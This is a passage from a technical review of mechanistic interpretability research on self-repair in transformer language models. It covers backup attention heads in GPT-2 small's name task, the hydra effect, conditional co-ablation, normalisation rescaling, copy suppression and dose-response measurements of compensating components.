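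Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the model on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. With two mentions of the recipient, the full model's logit difference was 2.12, which gives the right name about 89% of the probability that the two names share. With three mentions, which make the recipient the most repeated name, it was 1.23, or about 77%. The 26-head circuit did better in isolation than the full model, scoring 2.72 with two mentions and 3.17 with three, although it should have failed if it worked as described.

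They traced this to the test itself. Knocking out everything outside the circuit also cuts the paths that would carry the recipient's repetition to the duplicate-token heads. Only the subject's second mention reaches them, so the S-inhibition heads can hardly suppress the recipient's name by mistake. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second mentions of both names, which fits the model's weaker preference.

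Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found all the original heads again, with 92% of the connections shared for two mentions of the recipient and 85% for three. Most of the differences came from the extra mentions feeding into the same heads. GPT-2 small therefore seems to use the same mechanism when repetition stops being a reliable cue, rather than switching to a separate one. The conflicting inputs weaken its preference, whereas the written procedure would give no answer.

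The rule may also be broader than the name of the task suggests. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and interprets part of it as a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the only active negative head suppresses the subject's name, which helps the model give the right answer.

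### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they repeated their search on the damaged model. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary components, here the three name movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures how much removing $u$ changes the model's output, first with $S$ in place and then with $S$ already removed. The score is the growth in the effect:

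$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u),$$

where $\delta_u$ is the change in all the logits from removing $u$ alone and $\delta_{u|S}$ is the further change from removing $u$ after $S$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2,$$

with $p_i$ the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar{v}$ the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most, and a shift that affects all tokens equally counts for nothing. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, as does a head that never matters. A backup scores high. The method doesn't need to know the right answer to any prompt.

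Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be necessary. Their example resembles the toy standby system. Head $b$ supplies a signal $w$ to the output only when the primaries that normally supply it are missing, but $b$ is always active, as is a head $n$ that never affects the output. In the intact model, removing either head or slightly changing its activity has no effect on the output. The two heads have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so no score built from those three quantities can distinguish them. Once the primaries are gone, removing $b$ takes away $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

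They also show what the growth consists of. Two heads interact if removing both has a different effect from the sum of removing each. Three heads can have a further interaction that none of the pairs accounts for, and so on for larger groups. The change in a head's effect after the removal of $S$ is exactly the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$:

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}},$$

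where $I$ is the interaction of a group and $R$ runs over every non-empty subset of $S$. With three name movers there are seven such terms for each candidate: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Two measurements give their total without measuring any of them separately. This is bookkeeping and holds for any model, so it does not show that a head with a high score is doing the same job as the primaries. In practice the pairs carry most of the signal on this task, as a version that ignored the larger groups did almost as well.

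Gong and colleagues tested how highly the score ranks the eight documented backups among the 141 heads that are not name movers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard attribution score that uses only the intact model reached 0.665, and the effect size after removal, without subtracting the earlier effect, reached 0.758. Conditional co-ablation's ranking is good but far from perfect, since only four of its top eight heads are documented backups.

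The backup heads don't respond to just any damage of the size caused by removing the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 sets closest to the name movers in layer depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an AUC of about 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Backup heads are easier to identify in the intact model than the proof might suggest. The proof covers activations, gradients and single removals, but not what a head attends to. At the end of the prompt, the documented backups attend to the recipient's name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, without requiring knowledge of what name movers do.

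Removing both groups together confirms that each compensates for the loss of the other. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Erramilli found the same pattern with mean ablation, where removing the groups separately lowered the logit difference by 0.46 and 0.35, and removing them together lowered it by 1.87. With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference in Gong and colleagues' experiment was still about 1.27 in favour of the right name, and the model got 71% of the prompts right, so other parts of the model also support the right answer.

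In another experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their ordinary outputs, so that they could not react. Performance fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore does reduce the damage, although 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown. Other components presumably made up part of this loss too.

Adding the top eight heads from the ranking to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50, and the documented circuit scored 0.30. These figures measure only the effect of losing the name movers, so they are not comparable with the earlier 3.09. Nobody has shown that the larger circuit would hold up under the search that exposed failures in the original one.

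No other model has a documented set of backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models from six families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. In every model, this did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four heads with ten random ones. But in three models, including Llama, removing the four with the ten heads that had the largest individual effects did even more damage than using the ten from conditional co-ablation. The heads that matter after a removal often mattered before it too, so this is weaker evidence for hidden backups than the results on GPT-2 small.

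## Removing layers and heads on ordinary text: the hydra effect and its limits

The backup heads in GPT-2 small could have been peculiar to that model or to one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model while it recalled facts, and named it the hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda then looked for the effect on general text.

### Removing one layer at a time

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models. They treated all the attention heads in a layer as one unit. Their 1,209 prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact collection with the final fact left off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

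The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt, note its top choice for the next token, and record the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP layer on that token.
2. Run the model again and resample-ablate one layer at the last token position.
3. Record the direct effects of all later layers again, and subtract the old values from the new ones.
4. Repeat this with 15 alternative prompts, and then for every other layer.

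The changes in the later layers add up to what they call the compensatory effect. If the ablated unit is attention layer $k$, this is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l),$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are again the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP layer at the same depth runs after the attention layer.

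The replacement affects only the last position, so later attention layers can still read whatever the model has already computed about Honus Wagner at the position of his name. This makes compensation easier than if the experimenters had removed the information everywhere.

In illustrative examples of the hydra effect, removing one attention layer (layer 18 in one case) led attention layer 20 to add substantially more to the top token's logit. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they now lowered it less.

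Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. But Chinchilla 7B compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation.

Over the full set of prompts, the amount of self-repair depended on the depth of the removed layer. When a middle layer was removed, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Removing an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect on the answer, so later layers had little direct effect to restore. The last few layers do have direct effects, but few layers come after them to compensate.

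That figure comes from plotting the compensatory effect against the ablated layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean full restoration. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so removing one of these layers still lowered the top token's logit on average. With a slope of 0.7, removing a layer that added 2 to the top token's logit would lower that logit by only 0.6, because later layers would supply the other 1.4.

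The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This means the size of the response closely followed the size of the loss from prompt to prompt, not that the model repaired 92% of the damage. The fit would explain all of the variance even if the model always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

### Why the name overstates the effect

The hydra effect is named after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew two heads for each one Heracles cut off. McGrath and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison is inexact, since sometimes only one attention head grows in importance and the total effect still falls on average.

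The name is also misleading because much of the response involves no growth. After a fairly early attention layer is removed, changes in later attention layers contribute considerably to the response. By layer 22, the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLP layers suppressing the top token less, which is the released opposition seen in the toy systems. The 92% therefore comes from the layer that shows the least sign of one attention layer standing in for another.

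Newer models also commonly contain components that push against the model's own top choice. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the predicted token's logit into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. If the net contribution were 1 logit, some components would be adding 8 and others subtracting 7. Oskin attributes most of this opposition to general upkeep of the residual stream. There is plenty of opposition that an ablation could remove, but the figure describes intact models, so it doesn't show how much would disappear.

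### Single heads on general text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of language, and removing a whole attention layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda thought smaller ablations might give cleaner results. They used text from The Pile, a large and varied collection of documents, and resample-ablated one attention head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens for the GPT-2 models and for Pythia, a family of models trained on The Pile, and fewer for others such as Llama-7B. They tracked the token that actually came next in the text, while McGrath and colleagues tracked the model's top choice.

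In Pythia-1B, removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by clearly less than the head's direct effect, averaged over the million tokens. Some of these heads were in the last layer. Pythia runs the attention and MLP in each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP runs after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalisation could explain the smaller drop.

Averages over all tokens are hard to interpret because most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few of them. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. They found it for many heads in the later layers of all the model families. The amount varied a lot, even between heads in the same layer, and the repair was incomplete on average, leaving a small but noticeable loss.

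For individual tokens the results were much messier. The researchers plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M:

- Two of the heads, 20.6 and 22.11, showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token.
- For the other two, 20.14 and 23.1, the direct effect gave no clear indication of how much the logit would change. Head 20.14 often had a large direct effect, so the model may compensate for it almost completely.

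The repair ranged from negligible on some tokens to larger than the original contribution on others. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a simple rule, such as later components restoring 70% of every late head's effect, is plainly false. They think self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

This is compatible with the close fit at layer 23 of Chinchilla. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements, used only one kind of prompt and removed whole layers, and the 92% comes from the best layer. The remaining loss is also a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in either one can change it by a large proportion. Suppose a head adds 2 logits on each of two prompts, and later layers restore 1.2 on the first and 1.6 on the second when the head is removed. The response on the second prompt is a third larger, but the remaining loss is half as large, at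 0.4 logits instead of 0.8.

Expressing self-repair as a percentage of a head's direct effect exaggerates the noise further. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and the logit happens to rise by 0.05 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda tried discarding tokens with small direct effects and capping the percentages, but they warn that both choices change the result considerably. There is no trustworthy figure for the percentage of a head's effect that models restore on general text.

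The amount of repair can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies the same measure to head 9.9, one of the name movers, as the model is trained more on the name task. Self-repair of the head rose steadily at first, then its behaviour shifted abruptly. This result is preliminary and covers only one head, but it suggests that a head's place in the network does not alone determine how much self-repair occurs.

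Compensation also has limits when the damage is aimed at one particular prediction. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin found that removing about 13 of roughly 46,000 neurons and attention channels changed the predicted token, while removing 13 random ones did not. Yet the model still performs well without the three name movers, which contain 192 channels in total. One likely reason is that Oskin's search covered all the layers, so the selected components could include some that would otherwise have compensated for the loss of the rest.

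### Heads that nothing seems to replace

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally, without giving figures, that previous-token heads and induction heads, which work together to continue repeated text, don't seem to benefit from self-repair. They suggest that the tasks these heads perform may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them.

This may be partly because their measure covers only direct effects on the logit. A previous-token head mostly works by supplying information to other heads, so it has little direct effect to restore. Removing it also makes the heads that depend on it fail, which counts as breakage under this measure.

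Results from the name task fit the anecdote. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's documented induction heads, its logit difference fell by 1.34 from 2.57. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31, but removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. The groups are similar in size, so the gap probably reflects their different roles. The name movers perform the last step, and other heads that can copy a name run alongside or after them. But these backups depend on the same signal from the S-inhibition heads about which name to avoid, and without it they would have difficulty copying the right one. On this task, the model seems to have better backup for the final step than for the earlier steps.

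Weaker induction heads may provide some cover when the strongest are removed. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models and found that removing the ten next-strongest induction heads along with the top four did 1.8 to 6.9 times as much damage as removing ten random heads along with the top four. The weaker induction heads were therefore contributing something once the strongest four were gone. This could be ordinary sharing of work, as in the toy vote system.

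In another experiment, they removed a group of heads from GPT-2 small and then held each remaining head in turn at its original output, to measure how much repair it had been supplying. They then checked whether conditional co-ablation ranks the heads in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.20 when they removed name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, but only 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. All four correlations are weak, and they indicate which heads respond rather than how much damage the responses undo. Still, the result for induction heads suggests that some heads do react to the loss of induction heads. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of self-repair across types of head, which would be the natural way to test the anecdote.

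### What a restored logit leaves open

These experiments confirm that ablation can badly misjudge a component's importance, but Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for most circuit research. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides a large fraction of their effect. Ablation is more likely to misclassify borderline components, and it can miss a component if the repair is complete.

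A layer that compensates for a removed one may not be doing the same computation. When attention layer 20 adds more to the logit for "baseball" after layer 18 is removed, it may be retrieving Wagner's sport, as layer 18 did. It may also be relying on a cruder association, for instance between baseball and American names of a certain period. Either would raise the same logit, so a single score for the top token on ordinary factual prompts can't distinguish a backup for the same algorithm from a different heuristic that happens to agree.

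Besides raising one logit, a layer's output can contain information that later layers use for other purposes. McGrath and colleagues say they don't know whether the hydra effect also restores this information, and they suggest removing several layers in combination to find out. Rushing and Nanda call their own focus on direct effects a strong limitation for a similar reason.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this question because it compares whole output vectors. It measures the cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average was about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This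 happens in the intact model on nearly all tokens.

Patrawala and colleagues then hid one layer's output from the next layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In some cases, mostly in the earlier layers, the similarity became positive, so the next layer was writing some of what was missing. This suggests that compensation can extend beyond the answer's logit. But a vector that points partly in the right direction needn't contain the information that later layers use. They also caution that such a drastic change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the response may be unrelated to the ordinary corrections.

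They found no such pattern between neighbouring layers in two model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Yet GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads. Compensation therefore does not require correction between neighbouring layers, and the two could well be separate phenomena.

### Newer models and mixtures of experts

Few studies have directly measured self-repair in recent models. Ahmad and colleagues found compensation in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but only for judging statements true or false. Patrawala and colleagues and Gong and colleagues studied models of a similar generation. None of these models is comparable to the largest current systems.

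Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has a set of smaller networks called experts instead of a single MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested OLMoE, a 16-layer model that uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. They removed the selected experts one after another, starting with those the router weighted most heavily, and measured the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token) over 500 token positions.

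In the five early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of at most about 8% in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a fall of about 35% in that probability.

Self-repair would produce this pattern, since only the last layer has no later layers to compensate for it, but so would simpler causes. Removing one expert changed a layer's output 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first, so the early experts may contribute less. The remaining expert may also overlap with the seven removed. Engmann and colleagues measured the loss but not the direct effects of later layers, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

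*Accordion* (2026) studies a mixture-of-experts model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second run of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 0.0247 per token, while removing all three together raised it by only 0.0081. If the layers were backups for each other, removing them together would raise the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. The smaller joint increase could mean that the three layers depend on each other, so that removing one already makes the others much less useful, or that their effects partly offset each other. *Accordion* does not identify a compensation mechanism, and the result is better evidence that the layers interact than that the model repairs itself.

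None of these studies measures self-repair in a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Their methods would need some adapting, because they all look at the prediction of a single next token. A reasoning model could make a mistake after an ablation, correct it a few sentences later and still reach the right answer, but the logits at the first wrong token would show little or no repair.

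## What causes self-repair: graded interventions and rival explanations

Some self-repair doesn't involve backup components. Part of it comes from rescaling in the final normalisation, and part comes from components that suppress the answer and have less to suppress after an ablation. Researchers disagree about whether the backup components behind the rest stay inactive until something breaks or respond all the time, in proportion to what earlier components write.

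### Normalisation amplifies what is left

If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling alone did a noticeable share of the repair, though they had expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of it.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where only the normalisation can react. Let $r$ be the final stream, $L$ the direction that the model reads as the correct token's logit, and $S$ the scaling factor, so that the logit is $\ell = \langle r, L\rangle / S$. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the scaling factor to $S'$. The new logit is

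$$\ell' = \frac{\langle r + \Delta H, L\rangle}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

and subtracting the old one gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, so the stream has shrunk by about 2%. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so 38% of the expected drop is avoided without any component changing its output.

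Removing a head usually shrinks the stream. If the head's output is $h$, zeroing it changes the squared length of the stream from $|r|^2$ to $|r|^2 - 2\langle r, h\rangle + |h|^2$. Because $r$ includes $h$, the new length is smaller unless $h$ points fairly strongly against the rest of the stream. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably support it too, so their outputs tend to point the same way.

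Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M changed the size of the residual stream, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

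Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's lost direct effect. This estimate covers only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, so an average of 30% could also mean that normalisation more than replaced the head on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the others. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

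Rescaling also affects the model's choice less than the raw logit, because it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and a rival has 9, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the correct token and 0.18 to the rival, so the lead grows by only 0.02. Gupta and colleagues measured the logit difference between two names, and in GPT-2 XL normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits of repair. It became slightly harmful once they removed more than about 140 heads.

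### Components that push against the answer

Rushing and Nanda call released opposition anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads that contribution and adds $-0.7x$, for a total of $0.3x$. Zeroing the early component can also remove the later one's contribution, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the $0.7x$ difference counts as self-repair. This requires the later component to respond to the early one. If both respond only to some third signal, zeroing the early component leaves the $-0.7x$ in place and there is no self-repair.

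McGrath and colleagues had seen this pattern in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to a few neurons. When they ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect, on over 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most. In the three smaller models they tested, the neurons that repaired most had typically been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, but in Llama-7B this was true only of the top neuron.

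However, the neurons that contribute most to repair vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer shift a little after an ablation, and that these shifts mostly cancel out. A few strong neurons may match the layer's total repair even though many others also change.

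Attention heads do something similar. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that on ordinary text, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, mainly suppresses words that the model is already predicting and that appear in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the correct word, "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

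This explains why the negative heads suppress less on the name task once the name movers are gone, because there is less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the summed change in direct contribution across all the later heads. These two heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 suppresses a word, it leaves less for 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 often increases suppression by 11.10.

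How much suppression a model can release seems to depend on its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the name task, removing name-retrieving heads until each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B recovered only about 0.12. Suppressing heads had been subtracting 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had little suppression to release.

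The other heads also responded less in the larger model. With about 0.8 logits of damage, they offset roughly 80% of the part that released opposition had not repaired in Pythia-410M, but only 9% in Pythia-12B. Gupta and colleagues found that repair also shrinks with model size in OPT, a separate model family. Results from GPT-2 small may therefore overstate how well larger models withstand the same damage, at least on this task.

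### Varying the dose

Deleting an earlier signal gives only two measurements, one before and one after, so a component that switches on when the signal disappears can look exactly like one that responds in proportion to it. Ahmad and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by varying the signal's strength. On their dose scale, +1 is the ordinary value, 0 removes the difference between a prompt and its opposite, and −1 is the value from the opposite prompt.

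In their task, a model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that supply slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They set the core to different levels and measured how much later parts of the model contributed. Most of these parts are single neurons, but some are individual channels or patterns in the output of attention heads. Each part writes one fixed vector to the residual stream.

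To measure a part's contribution $E$ at a given dose, they set the core of the statement's opposite twin to the matching dose, then replaced the part's activation on the statement with its activation on the twin. $E$ is the resulting drop in the model's preference for the right verdict. Later components can still change in response to the replacement, so $E$ is a total effect.

They find that the contribution follows a straight line:

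$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. The slope $\gamma$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through this part, and "own" is what the part still contributes at a dose of 0. A part with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A part with a positive slope is a relay. It passes the signal on, so damage to the core weakens it as well, which is breakage rather than repair.

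Take a counterweight with own = 1.0 and $\gamma$ = −1.5:

| Dose on the core | Own contribution | Response to the core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 1.0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |

Between the first two rows, the part goes from opposing the right verdict by 0.5 to supporting it by 1.0. Neither the 1.0 nor the −1.5 has changed, and the part would have responded the same way to a natural change in the core's signal. An experimenter who compares only these two rows could wrongly conclude that the model has recruited a backup.

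Testing an intermediate dose can distinguish between the two explanations. If the response is linear, a dose of +0.5 should give a contribution of 0.25, halfway between −0.5 and 1.0. If the part works like a switch, its contribution should be either −0.5 or 1.0, depending on its threshold.

The scale also suggests why self-repair is so noisy. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose varies across prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues calculated these doses for two of GPT-2 small's name movers and found that they fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. If later parts of the model respond in proportion to the dose, their responses will vary just as widely.

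### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts that come after the core in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 relays. These proportions don't apply to the whole model, because the researchers selected parts whose output vectors favour or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie".

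They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these new measurements with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The figure of 68 comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, which a curved response can also pass. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did, so the true responses bend slightly. Beyond a dose of −1 they level off, so the law no longer holds there.

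Each measurement is also an average over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a part switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still rise gradually. All four models were tested on only one true/false task, and every measurement comes from the single position where the verdict appears.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they could respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

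Head 11.10 was an exception because its response curved. The response became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7, which suggests that 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal through 10.7. The other two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

Other experiments point to graded responses. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input. The more of the output they added, the further the head's direct effect fell.

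Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in the parts they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures don't conflict, because the experiments differ in two ways:

- Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which tends to shrink the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with the opposite one, which need not shrink it. At high doses the stream even grew in Gemma and Qwen on true statements.
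- The 30% is a share of a head's direct effect on one token's raw logit. The 4.5% is a share of the change in one part's contribution to the gap between two verdicts, and rescaling affects gaps less.

Some of these parts also switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. A change in normalisation alone can't explain this, because dividing by a different positive number can't reverse a sign. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't cover deletion, for which they still recommend controlling for normalisation.

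### Dormant backups or standing responses

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in real self-repair, including that of the backup name movers, ablation only reveals a response that was already there, unlike in the toy standby system.

Their evidence supports a graded response, but the word "counterweight" can mislead. A head with own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −0.1 contributes 0.4 in the intact model and 0.5 without the core's signal. Its slope is negative, so it counts as a counterweight, although it never opposes the answer. It also helps more when the main heads fail, as people expect a backup to do. The finding that all seven heads are counterweights therefore doesn't rule out that some are backups.

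Only four of the eight documented backups followed the law in this test. Two others, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the core, so they can't respond to it. The last two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, active, so these two might respond only to a larger loss.

The evidence for dormant parts comes from heads that matter more after other heads are removed, which conditional co-ablation identifies. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on an intact model can miss a dormant backup, but the proof doesn't show that any language model has one. Their experiments compare a head before and after other heads are completely removed, so they can't show whether it responds gradually to partial removal.

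McDougall and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits both sets of results. They found from the weights that the name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to a name and the backup heads attend less to it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more strongly. On this account, the name movers inhibit the backup heads in every ordinary run.

Ahmad and colleagues' analysis of the weights supports this. Across the ten later heads, the strength of a head's response correlates at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output aligns with the part of the head that determines where it attends.

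It is less clear what the backups respond to. Most of them must respond to something in the name movers' output other than the recipient's name itself, because they barely changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the component of that output that directly raises the name's logit.

Where researchers have varied the signal gradually, the response has mostly changed gradually too, so a simple on/off switch is unlikely for those parts. The backups are still real in that they can copy the right name and do so more strongly after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a part that barely responds in the intact model but switches on after an ablation.

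### What a positive intercept means

In the worked example, the counterweight still contributes 1.0 when the core carries no signal, at a dose of 0. At that dose, the core has the same value for a true statement and its false twin. If the counterweight received information about the verdict only through the core, its activation would also be the same for both, and swapping the two activations would change nothing. A nonzero intercept therefore means that some other route carries information about the verdict, and a positive one means that this information favours the right answer.

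Steady opposition explains why the support was hidden in the intact model, but not where that support came from. So part of what looked like recruitment was real support, even though nothing switched on.

Real counterweights often differ from the example. About a third of the 52 have a positive intercept, and most of these intercepts are very small. The strongest counterweight in each of the four models has a negative intercept, so on average it still opposes the correct verdict at a dose of 0. It starts to support that verdict only when the core's signal points the wrong way. This requires no information about whether the statement is true, because opposing the core's output, which is now wrong, is enough.

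The models' preference for the right verdict clearly has sources outside the core. With the core's signal fully reversed, the models kept 43% to 47% of their original preference. Reversing the core had lowered that preference, so what remained must have come from elsewhere.

A second route doesn't necessarily implement a second rule. The core and the counterweight might both use the same earlier result, or the counterweight might rely on a looser association between the words in the statement. Either would produce a positive intercept, so we can't tell from the intercept alone whether the model runs one algorithm or two heuristics.

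### Why training would produce self-repair

No component fails when people use a language model normally, so it is not obvious why training would produce protection against failure.

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, the random disabling of parts during training, since Chinchilla 7B compensates without it. Dropout could still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, but Pythia also differs from GPT-2 by using separate matrices to read tokens and to score them, so dropout may not be the reason. Corrections between neighbouring layers show the opposite pattern. Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2 or Phi, and they point out that both designs include dropout.

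McGrath and colleagues suggest "natural dropout" as an alternative explanation. Training adjusts all of a model's weights at once, and an update might occasionally break a component. A network that could withstand this would have an advantage during training, even if the protection had no use afterwards. They call this a conjecture and don't test it.

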